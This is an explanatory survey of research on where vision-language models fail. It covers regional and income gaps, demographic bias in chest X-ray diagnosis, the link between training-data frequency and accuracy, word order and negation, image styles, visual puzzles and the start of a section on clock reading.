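Collections designed for geographical balance can miss the same objects. GeoDE, for example, is used to compare how well models recognise objects in different regions, but it has only 40 categories. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled collection, such as the calabash, a gourd used as a container. GeoDE has categories for none of them, ImageNet for 8 and the much larger Open Images for 61. A model could therefore be equally accurate across regions on GeoDE and still fail to recognise many things that people in those regions use.

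Better models haven't closed the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) compared image models on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs and found that the models it rated best were more accurate for every income group, but gained more percentage points for richer households. For example, if accuracy rose by a quarter for everyone, from 40% to 50% for poor homes and from 60% to 75% for rich ones, the gap would grow from 20 points to 25. These results are for CLIP and image classifiers, so a current assistant that can use the rest of the room as a clue may do better.

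### Cultures and languages

Leading models now do very well on some tests of local knowledge. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) is a Japanese test with 600 questions about Japanese culture and 720 on general academic subjects. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on the cultural questions and 80.4% on the general ones, according to The Aggregate Digest. On *JAMMEval* (2026), a corrected collection of seven Japanese tests, the same model scored above 90% on every task, including those on culture.

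The first result shows that a model trained largely on English can learn a great deal about another culture. It doesn't mean that Gemini knows Japanese culture better than physics, because the general questions are probably harder for other reasons. Japan is a rich country with a huge amount of material online, so the result may not extend to places with much less. Specialised training can also help. Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B, a small model with Japanese-specific pretraining, did better on the cultural tasks than other models of its size.

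The gap in scores between languages has narrowed to a few points for most languages, but some still lag. The Aggregate Digest lists OpenAI's results on translated versions of MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Each figure is the best score among three OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o3.

| Language | Best score |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 91.1% |
| Hindi | 89.9% |
| Japanese | 89.8% |
| Bengali | 89.2% |
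| Swahili | 88.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.6% |

The models give wrong answers about twice as often to questions in Yoruba as to questions in Spanish. The questions have a fixed set of answers, so these error rates don't measure how well the models write in each language.

Tests of geographical knowledge also give mixed results. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tests models on the same questions in 17 languages. The five models that answered in all 17 varied by at most 5.7 points between their best and worst languages. In the same setting, eight of nine models were more accurate about high-income regions than low-income ones, by up to 5.8 points. When the models could retrieve facts from a database, four did better on high-income regions and five on low-income ones.

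When given the correct reference material, every model did worst on questions about low-income regions. But that material was typically 1.4 times as long for questions about high-income regions, which may be why the models did better on those.

The gaps are larger when a model has to identify where a photograph was taken. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country almost every time for North America, Russia and Australia. Accuracy fell sharply in countries that the paper describes as having less training data or more ambiguous scenery, although the models' training data isn't public. Default guesses may also explain some of the pattern, since a model that defaults to "United States" whenever it is unsure will be right about most American photographs.

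### Chest X-rays

Unequal accuracy can do more serious harm in medicine, where a missed diagnosis delays treatment. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a matching model built by further training OpenAI's CLIP on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, paired with the radiologists' reports. CheXzero diagnoses pneumonia, for example, by checking whether an X-ray matches "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia".

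The study used five collections of X-rays from the US, Spain and Vietnam. Its main measure was underdiagnosis, or how often the model labelled a sick patient healthy. On the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, and higher still for combinations of these groups, such as Black women. Among women, the rates for ages 18 to 40 and over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

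The team also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. CheXzero was at least as accurate as the radiologists on the three conditions the paper highlights, but had larger gaps between groups on all three. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, seem too small for so few images and probably come from comparing resampled estimates. The gaps also recur across hospitals, which is better evidence that they are real.

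On the Spanish data, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48 findings examined, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45 of them. The most extreme gaps, such as 100 points between age groups for breathing tubes in the neck, are based on few cases.

A shortage of training images doesn't easily explain these results. Women account for 48% of the images in the Boston collection, which has nearly as many images of patients aged 18 to 40 as of those over 80. The groups that CheXzero underdiagnosed also had fewer false alarms, which suggests a tendency to label these patients healthy more than a weaker ability to read their X-rays.

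Base rates learned in training could produce this pattern. A simple classifier could use CheXzero's image vectors to pick out patients aged 18 to 40 with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Black patients with a score of 0.78. The radiologists could barely do better than chance on race. The frequency of diagnoses also differed between groups in the data. If younger patients are more often healthy, a model that can detect age can reduce its average error by favouring "healthy" when a young person's X-ray is unclear. Yang and colleagues suggest that demographic information may drive the bias, but they didn't establish this experimentally.

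Training on image-report pairs isn't clearly the cause either. Compared with a similarly accurate conventional classifier trained on labelled diagnoses, CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on new patients from the Boston hospital but generally larger gaps on data from elsewhere. Adding the patient's sex, age or race to the prompt reduced CheXzero's bias for some findings, such as lung opacity, but not for pneumonia.

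## How many examples of a thing does a model need before it can recognise it?

There is no set number. Models do better on things that appear more often in their training data, but each further gain in accuracy takes many more examples than the last. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in CLIP models and image generators. In later tests, multimodal large language models also did worse on rare things, but the results give less support to the exact relationship between accuracy and the number of examples.

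### Counting concepts

The team took its concepts from 27 test datasets: 17 for classifying images, two for matching images with captions and eight for generating images. The concepts included class names such as "goldfish", activities such as "brushing teeth", and the nouns in captions and prompts. The team dropped concepts with fewer than five test examples, which left 4,029.

It then counted each concept in five training sets, the largest of which was LAION-400M. It built an index of the captions containing each word. For a phrase, it looked for captions containing all of the words, so a caption about a pig farm in Guinea could match "guinea pig". It searched the images with a tagging model, RAM++. An example counted only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image, which would exclude false matches like the pig farm.

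Captions often don't match their images. In YFCC-15M, a set of photographs from Flickr, the caption and image had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M.

A tagging model may miss rare or difficult things, which would give them low counts for the same reason that CLIP fails on them. However, the relation also held when the team counted only mentions in captions.

### The log-linear relation

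Udandarao and colleagues grouped the concepts by frequency and averaged the accuracy of ten CLIP models within each group. The averages lay close to a straight line when frequency was on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching training examples)

The slope b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds, and a sets the overall level. Both vary with the model and the test. Suppose a is 20 and b is 10:

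| Matching examples | Accuracy | Extra examples needed for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | |
| 1,000 | 50% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 90,000 |

Each gain of 10 points requires ten times as much data as the one before, hence "exponential data" in the paper's title. Doubling the number of examples adds only three points, whether the model starts with 100 or 100,000.

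The formula also implies that more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap between common and rare concepts. With ten times as much data in the same mix, accuracy on every concept rises by 10 points, so a concept that started with 100 examples stays 30 points behind one that started with 100,000. Rare concepts can catch up only when the line flattens, which it must eventually do because accuracy can't exceed 100%. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with 100 billion training examples. Scores on many common Western-centred tests levelled off, while tests of cultural diversity still showed larger gains.

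The relation also held for matching images with captions and for 24 image generators. The main measure for the generators was an automatic score of how attractive pictures look, which is a poor guide to whether they show the right thing. But automatic scores of how well pictures matched their prompts showed similar trends, as did human ratings.

Averaging within groups makes the relationship between frequency and performance look more regular than it is for individual concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) redrew the plot for CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using 25 groups of 40 ImageNet classes. Even with this averaging, some groups of frequent classes scored low.

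### Two controls

If a training set contains a million pictures of dogs, some of them probably look almost exactly like the dogs in the test, which could explain why models are more accurate on common concepts. To test this, the team took 200 million image-text pairs from LAION and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with frequency in the same way.

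The other control varied the mix of concepts. Web datasets resemble each other even when their makers collect and filter them differently, with correlations between their concept frequencies ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. A relation found in all of them could therefore come from a shared feature of the web. Udandarao and colleagues repeated the analysis on CLIP models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix, and found the log-linear relation again.

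This is useful evidence against the idea that rare things are inherently harder to recognise, since a concept that is rare on the web need not be rare in SynthCI-30M. It isn't conclusive, because image generators also learn from web data and draw rare things badly. A model in this experiment could recognise a concept poorly because the synthetic pictures of it were wrong.

### Rare concepts and the meaning of "zero-shot"

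More than two-thirds of the concepts appeared in the training sets at almost negligible rates. The team chose 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 test images of them. It named the test "Let It Wag!", after the long tail of rare items in a frequency chart. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for the more capable models. Image generators, including three versions of Stable Diffusion, also had trouble drawing rare concepts such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

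The term "zero-shot" has two meanings. When engineers say that CLIP classifies images zero-shot, they usually mean that it matches the images to class names without training on the test dataset. The stronger meaning is that a model recognises kinds of things it has never seen. Udandarao and colleagues argue that CLIP's scores don't demonstrate this, because its training data contained the things in the tests, often many thousands of times.

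The term "zero-shot" is still accurate in its narrower sense, which describes a useful ability. A shop, for example, can sort its photographs by product without labelling any first. But a high zero-shot score may mainly reflect how well the training data covered the test. The study also can't show how models perform on things absent from their training data, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

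More recent CLIP-type models still often fail to recognise unusual concepts. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 560 such concepts, including fictional and culturally specific ones. The best model recognised 79.8% of the images in the full set and 59.6% in a harder subset. Models released in 2025 averaged 72.5% on the full set, slightly below the 74.6% for those from 2024.

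The result for the harder subset needs caution because Luo and colleagues selected images that an older CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned concepts. This selection would include difficult images, but also any that a web search had returned by mistake.

### Rarity or difficulty?

Rare concepts often differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. Many of the rarest are species that only a specialist could tell apart, so a model might fail on them even with plenty of examples.

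*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) found examples of both problems in multimodal models small enough to run on local devices. The models identified the mule deer, a familiar North American animal, only 3.1% of the time because they confused it with a close relative. They identified the aardvark 17.1% of the time, but their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. An aardvark looks like almost nothing else, so lack of familiarity is the likelier explanation. More photographs would probably help models recognise the aardvark, but for the mule deer they need captions that reliably distinguish it from its relative.

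The best evidence that frequency itself matters comes from experiments that change it. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling* trained CLIP on rare concepts more often than usual. This model beat an ordinary one on the rarest ImageNet classes after training on only half as many examples in total, and did almost as well on the common ones. The difficulty of the rare classes can't explain the improvement, because both models were tested on the same classes.

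Qu and Xie (2025) found in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* that how accurately a model recognises a concept depends both on how often the concept appears in the training data and on how often it appears there with the other things in the picture.

### Multimodal large language models

As with social bias, results for CLIP may not carry over to a chat assistant built on it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that multimodal language models fail on noticeably different ImageNet classes than either conventional classifiers or matching models such as SigLIP.

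Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of frequency in a multimodal language model in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* They counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in the public data used to connect CLIP to a language model in LLaVA-1.5. The model was right 82.7% of the time for classes with more than 10,000 mentions and 3.0% of the time for classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76.

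The CLIP encoder's accuracy on a class showed no link with how often that class appeared in LLaVA's training data, so the rare classes weren't simply harder to recognise from the image. A simple classifier trained on LLaVA's internal states identified 77.1% of ImageNet pictures, while the best method of getting an answer from LLaVA itself reached only 47.6%. The internal states contained the information, but the model hadn't learned to connect it with the right words.

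Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the connector on ImageNet, which has about 1,280 training pictures per class. Accuracy rose to 85.7%, and the correlation with the original frequencies disappeared. On other datasets, ordinary captions that mentioned the class name worked nearly as well as direct questions and answers. A multimodal model therefore needs enough examples for the encoder to learn what a thing looks like, and enough in later training to link that appearance to its name.

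For commercial models, researchers have to estimate frequency from public sources:

- **Products.** *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) grouped products by how many images of them it found online. Gemini and GPT-4 scored 79–82% on the most common products, 48–51% on those with thousands of images and 30–32% on specialised equipment with fewer than 500. The paper describes the last group as a test of "genuine zero-shot capability", but a few hundred images is still more than none.
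- **Minecraft models.** In *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o had to work out what players had built in the game. Its accuracy rose with the frequency of the answer in a large text collection, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 for two ways of grouping the answers. Frequency in text may matter in its own right, or it may simply track frequency in images.
- **Named things.** Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, asked models to name landmarks, species, logos and other things in 3,500 pictures. The questions that more models failed tended to have answers that rank lower in the word frequencies of MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP.

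Gemini 3 Pro led WorldVQA's original results in January 2026 with 47.4%. By July, Kimi (2026) reported 56.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 51.0% for its own Kimi K3 on a variant called ForceAnswer. These scores understate how well the models do on an ordinary mix of pictures. Zhou and colleagues removed every question that all five models in a trial answered correctly, and some other easy ones. They also required specific names, so "dog" is marked wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

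Users can't rely on a model to indicate when something is unfamiliar. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to rate its confidence, it gave a rating of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases, although it was right less than half the time.

Choosing a name from a list also takes less knowledge than producing it. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found that every model it tested was far better at choosing the right answer than at naming a species unprompted. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how many rare species a model would name in ordinary use. The paper attributes the remaining errors to the scarcity of rare species on the web, partly because larger models improved little on exact names, but it didn't test this explanation by varying the training data.

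These experiments support a link between frequency and accuracy in multimodal language models, but they don't establish that accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in frequency. Establishing that would require counts from the models' training data, which is undisclosed.

### Can the language model fill the gap?

A person who has read that an okapi has striped legs and a head like a giraffe's might recognise one at first sight. A language model has been trained on far more such descriptions than any person has read, so it could in principle use them to make up for a lack of images.

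*FishNet++* (2025) gave models written descriptions of 35,133 fish species and asked which one a picture showed. GPT-4o identified 17.9% of the frequent species but only 1.2% of the rare ones. Choosing among so many descriptions is an extreme task, though, and a model might do better with a shortlist of ten.

In *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of help, which comes from facts the language model can already supply when given a thing's name. They built nine models from three encoders and three language models, then asked questions such as how many galleries a pictured museum has. They kept only questions that the model could answer when given the museum's name, and dropped any it could answer without either the name or the picture.

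The team measured how well an encoder recognised each thing by having it rank all the candidate names by how well they matched the picture. Accuracy fell as the correct name dropped down the ranking, even though the language model had learned the facts. With CLIP as the encoder, accuracy dropped from the best-recognised group to the worst by 21% for one language model, 87% for another and 100% for the third. The model with the 87% drop did well until the correct name ranked below about 3,000th, then failed abruptly. Up to a point, partial recognition by the encoder can apparently be enough for the language model to answer correctly.

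The threshold doesn't contradict the log-linear relation, because these rankings measure recognition, not the number of training examples. The threshold suggests that a small loss of recognition in the encoder can sometimes cause a large loss in the finished model.

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model on questions about the same things while keeping the encoder frozen. For the things CLIP recognised worst, this didn't help, and it lowered the accuracy of two of the three models by about a third. Zhang and colleagues had succeeded with a frozen encoder, but they used ImageNet classes, most of which CLIP could already tell apart. Liang and colleagues got better results by first training the encoder on pictures paired with names.

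## Can models handle new combinations, negation and unfamiliar kinds of image?

Pictures combine familiar things in more ways than any training set covers, so a model can recognise each thing in a picture without understanding the whole. A model trained on millions of pictures of dogs and cats may still confuse "the dog chases the cat" with "the cat chases the dog". It may also ignore the "no" in "a street with no cars", or fail to recognise a cat drawn in charcoal. CLIP and similar matching models are still poor at word order and negation, but they do well on drawings, largely because their training data included drawings. Some multimodal large language models handle word order much better but still perform unevenly on unfamiliar visual puzzles.

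### Word order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of word order. It has 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each caption matches only one of the pictures, so a model can't solve an item from the text alone.

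The model scores all four pairings of picture and caption. It passes an item only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones:

group score = 1 if min(correct pairings) > max(wrong pairings), otherwise 0

Chance is 16.7%, because four random numbers can fall in 24 equally likely orders and 4 of those pass. Crowd workers, who judged one picture and one caption at a time, reached 85.5%. No model in the original study beat chance. The best, VinVL, scored 14.5%, and CLIP scored 8.0%.

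A model can score below chance without having the word order backwards. If it rates one caption higher whichever picture it is given, it fails every time, so a small fixed preference is enough to push the score towards zero. Most models scored 0% on items whose two pictures came from the same photo series, which Thrush and colleagues take as a sign that the models always chose the same picture or caption.

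Winoground also tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or barely grammatical text.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test called ARO, with more than 50,000 cases. Nearly 24,000 of them show a picture and ask the model to choose between a caption and its reverse, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". About 29,000 more swap the descriptions of two objects, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP scored 63% on the reversed captions and 62% on the swapped descriptions, where guessing would score 50%. BLIP, another image-text model, scored 88% on the swapped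 descriptions, but for the picture of the horse it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%.

### Why matching teaches so little about order

CLIP's training task rarely requires word order, because the wrong captions in a batch belong to other, mostly unrelated pictures. If the picture shows a dog chasing a cat and the other captions are about kitchens, cars and weddings, the words "dog" and "cat" are enough to identify the right caption.

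Suppose that one web caption in a million describes a cat chasing a dog. When a model is trained to match a picture of a dog chasing a cat to its caption, a batch of 30,000 image-caption pairs would include the reversed caption only about 3% of the time. A model that ignores word order would therefore do almost as well in training as one that uses it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of every caption in two standard image-search collections. Most models found the right match nearly as often as before. Cutting each picture into nine pieces and rearranging them also made little difference. The captions contained plenty of information about who did what to whom, but models could solve the task without it.

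A model that ignores word order will predict the next word badly, so the language model in a multimodal system has learned a great deal about word order from text. Whether it can connect that order with a picture still depends on the information it receives from the image encoder.

To make word order matter in training, the team added a false copy of each caption with some of its words swapped, called a hard negative. They also put similar pictures in the same batch. Fine-tuning CLIP this way produced NegCLIP, which raised the score from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on descriptions.

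### Tests that didn't need the picture

Part of that improvement may have come from learning what false captions look like. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one rating the plausibility of sentences and the other checking their grammar, on ten existing tasks. On nine of the ten, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Simple rules had produced the false captions, and many were absurd or garbled, such as "Olives and grape inside a plate". A plausibility check also always picks the horse eating the grass, but it would fail on pictures that contradict common knowledge.

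The team then built a fairer test of 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, people removed any that happened to be true, and the team balanced the rest so that the text-only models scored about 50%. The 17 CLIP models did well when the false caption replaced an object, with the best right about 97% of the time. When the false caption swapped two objects that were both in the picture, the best model scored 67%, while people scored 99%.

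Hard negatives also helped less on SugarCrepe. Training on swapped captions raised accuracy from 69% to 94% on swapped captions made by the old rules, but only from 71% to 76% on SugarCrepe's.

A real gain on SugarCrepe can have more than one cause. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested each part of a caption twice, in a short sentence and in the full caption. For example, a model might choose between "sofa" and "chair" in "There is a sofa in the image", then make the same choice within a long description of the room. CLIP chose correctly 69.5% of the time with short sentences and lost about 2.3% of that accuracy with full captions. CE-CLIP, a version trained on hard negatives, reached 72.6% with short sentences but lost 3.7% of its accuracy with full captions. Its SugarCrepe score had risen from 81% to 87%, alongside better recognition of the parts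 and slightly worse handling of the whole caption.

These figures also suggest that many apparent failures to combine things are failures to recognise them, since CLIP got three in ten of the short sentences wrong. However, the test replaces one part at a time and never swaps two, so it doesn't measure whether a model knows which description belongs to which object.

All the model families tested, including multimodal large language models, became less accurate as captions grew longer. Adding objects made models worse at checking objects, and adding relations made them worse at checking relations, but adding one type of detail had little effect on how well they checked the others.

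### The newest scores on combinations

Matching models have barely improved on Winoground since 2022. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 of them, and the best, a SigLIP-2 model, scored 15.2%. That is still below chance and less than one point above VinVL's 2022 score.

Multimodal large language models have improved much more. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1 under the usual scoring, compared with the previous record of 58.75%, which other researchers had reached with GPT-4V and elaborate prompting. The team used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, because the method needs the probabilities behind a model's answers, and GPT-5 didn't provide them at the time of the tests.

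Zhu and colleagues also argue that the usual scoring hides ability. Their alternative asks only whether the two correct pairings have a higher total than the two wrong ones. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Picture B | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Picture A scores slightly higher with the wrong caption, so the model fails under the usual rule. It passes under the new rule because the correct pairings add up to 0.55 and the wrong ones to 0.51. Under the new rule, GPT-4.1 rises to 91.38% and a small SigLIP model rises from 10.25% to 67%.

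Much of the jump comes from an easier test, because guessing now gives 50% instead of 16.7%. SigLIP's 67% is about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. This still shows that the model's scores respond to word order, but too weakly to overcome its fixed preferences. The claim that GPT-4.1 has overtaken people is less convincing, because the new scoring uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one picture, and the crowd workers, who saw one pair at a time, couldn't use it.

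Winoground's paired photographs usually differ in almost everything, including the setting, people and lighting, so a model can sometimes match them without understanding word order. Delisle and Perona removed this help by generating 80 detailed scenes and editing one thing at a time, for example by turning a red tin blue. This produced 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ in about 8% of their pixels on average, compared with roughly 97% in Winoground and several other tests. All 22 matching models scored below chance, and the best scored 13.9%.

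When one object changed colour, the models passed between 17% and 52% of the items, but when two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%. The models can apparently detect that a scene contains something red and something blue, but not which object has which colour. Delisle and Perona conclude from the low scores that the models systematically choose the wrong arrangement. However, a fixed preference for one caption would produce the same scores, and they also report that CLIP has such preferences. In a test of prepositions, CLIP was right 92% of the time when the answer was "on" and 22% when it was "under".

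Among the multimodal large language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a 200-item sample, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. These models had to choose between two options in a prompt, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the matching models. The order of the options also caused errors. When asked to choose a picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 30.0% if it came second, so the team asked each question in both orders. None of the three is a current leading model, and the best models may do considerably better.

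### Negation

Because of reporting bias, matching models see few examples of the word "no" in training. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of about 79,000 examples covering photographs, video and medical images. In the search task, a query specifies what the picture should and should not contain, as in "a beach with no people". In the other task, the model chooses among four captions that assert or deny that certain objects are present, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

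The models often performed at about chance level. Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on millions of generated captions with negation, which improved the success rate on negated searches by 10% and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by 28%. Missing training examples therefore explain at least part of the failure, though the fine-tuned models still made many mistakes.

Training on negated captions can also teach a model to react to the negating word without understanding it. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with false captions made by adding "no" or "not" to true ones. Accuracy on the same kind of false caption rose from 61% to 99.5%, but scores on SugarCrepe, which contains no such captions, barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the model learned to reject any caption containing "no" or "not". A search engine built on such a model would rank a photo of an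 empty street low for "a street with no cars". SugarCrepe leaves out negation because a model could identify the false caption from the negating word alone.

The training data therefore needs both true and false captions that contain "no". In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) generated 16.4 million training captions of 12 types. Two of these types use sentences such as "There is no table that is plastic" and "There is at least one cat that is to the right of the bowl". Either "no" or "at least one" can be correct, depending on the picture.

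Researchers trained several models released between 2019 and 2022 to judge whether a caption fits its picture. On the researchers' own test, ViLBERT's score rose from 49% to 76% for sentences about an object's description, and from 49.5% to 59% for sentences about its position or another relation. On VALSE, a test by a different group, its score rose from 48% to 60% on whether something exists, but its average over all topics rose only from 49% to 53%. Guessing gives 50% on both tests. Most of the benefit was therefore limited to captions like those in the training set.

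### Drawings and paintings

CLIP at first seemed to handle unfamiliar image styles far better than a conventional classifier. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a classifier trained on ImageNet. Both correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same kinds of object, the classifier scored 25.2% and CLIP 60.2%. On a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other depictions, the classifier scored 37.7% and CLIP 88.9%.

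The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because CLIP had probably seen sketches in training and the classifier had not. The classifier learned from ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web, where drawings, clip art and paintings are common.

CLIP differed from the classifier in other ways that could have made it robust. It learned from captions instead of fixed labels, its dataset was much larger, and its training objective was different. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. In one experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for more than 400,000 ImageNet photographs, then compared models trained on the same pictures with captions and with labels. The models trained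 with captions were no more robust. The team concluded that the main cause of CLIP's robustness was the diversity of its training images.

This left open how close the training images have to be to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed pictures from a LAION training set if they were closer to the test images than ImageNet's own training photographs are. CLIP did worse on some tests when retrained on the remaining pictures, but its overall performance remained high. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't account for most of CLIP's robustness.

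A second study from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), removed whole styles from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted LAION images into photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on each set. A model trained only on photographs lost a significant part of CLIP's usual accuracy on renditions. The group concludes that training on web data creates an illusion of generalising to new styles, because the data already contains those styles.

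The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a violin without having trained on a nearly identical sketch, but it does much better if it has trained on sketches. That is still useful generalisation, and for most users it hardly matters whether the style was new to the model. It does matter for kinds of image that are rare on the web, such as the output of a new type of medical scanner.

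### Abstract puzzles

Visual puzzles from intelligence tests are unfamiliar in another way, because the model has to work out a rule from the picture itself. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) collects 1,391 of them. The abstract puzzles use shapes and patterns, and the natural ones apply the same types of rule to realistic objects and scenes. One natural puzzle shows a frog's egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the model has to choose what comes next. Every puzzle has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

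The scores below are averages over five types of puzzle. The human scores come from 20 people who answered a sample of 300 puzzles with no time limit.

| | Abstract | Natural | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 earlier models | 26.8% | 41.3% | 512 or 1,024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 78.2% | 1,024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% | 1,024 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 70.9% | 67.0% | 16,384 |
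| People | 90.3% | 97.7% | |

The earlier models scored close to chance on abstract puzzles, while the three frontier models from 2026 averaged 53.1%. The test conditions probably explain part of this gap. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which is designed to reason at length, was limited to only 512 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had sixteen times the output limit of its two closest rivals, so its lead on abstract puzzles may come partly from being able to reason at greater length. The team also shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels (500 by 500 for a square image) and gave each model one attempt per puzzle.

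In some categories, tools changed the results more than a new generation of models did. OpenAI's older o3 scored 48.6% on natural puzzles about three-dimensional shapes, and 96.4% when it could crop and rotate the image and run code, compared with 96.7% for people. On abstract puzzles overall, tools raised o3's average only from 33.8% to 50.4%.

Models sometimes recognise the picture correctly and still answer wrongly. For 209 natural puzzles, the team asked five models to describe the image before answering. The three strongest, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the wrong answer in 9–12% of the cases where their description was correct.

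### Interpolation or general skill?

Researchers interpret results like these in two ways. Some think models interpolate, handling cases that lie between their training examples and failing outside that range. Others think models trained on sufficiently varied data acquire general skills, such as matching a description to the right object, that they can apply to new material. The first view predicts a sharp drop in performance when a whole style or type of contrast is missing from the training data, and the second predicts a small one.

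For matching models, the evidence favours interpolation. Removing renditions from the training data greatly reduces accuracy on renditions, and training on one kind of false caption helps mainly with that kind. The relation between frequency and accuracy for single concepts also supports this. DreamLIP is a partial exception. Its developers trained it on 30 million images with detailed generated captions and matched separate parts of each caption to the image. It passed 18.6% of CompoSET's items with exchanged colours, more than three times as many as any other matching model. Richer captions may therefore teach a model something about which description belongs to which object, although 18.6% is barely above chance.

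The case for general skills is stronger for multimodal large language models. The frontier models solved about three-quarters of the natural puzzles in VRIQ, and they can't have memorised the answers because the puzzles were newly written. But they may have been trained on similar puzzles, and their developers don't disclose enough to check. Winoground has been public since 2022, so GPT-4.1's score on it is weaker evidence.

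A model that had learned rotation in general should do similarly well on abstract and natural puzzles about rotated figures. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of the abstract puzzles and only 35.1% of the natural ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 55.1% of the abstract puzzles and 80.4% of the natural ones. The puzzles aren't matched one to one, and shrinking the images may have hurt one set more than the other, but neither problem easily explains why the two models have opposite strengths.

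## Have models learned to read a clock, or only the clocks they were shown?

Clock reading is a convenient case for deciding between interpolation and general skill. One short rule covers every ordinary clock with hands, and researchers can draw as many clocks as they like with known times. For hour h and minute m, the angles clockwise from 12 are:

hour hand = 30h + m ÷ 2 degrees

minute hand = 6m degrees

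To read an analogue clock, a person has to find the hands, decide which is which and work out the time from their angles. At ten past ten, for example, the hour hand is at 305° and the minute hand at 60°. Someone who knows the rule can read 4:37 as easily as 10:10, on a wristwatch or a station clock.

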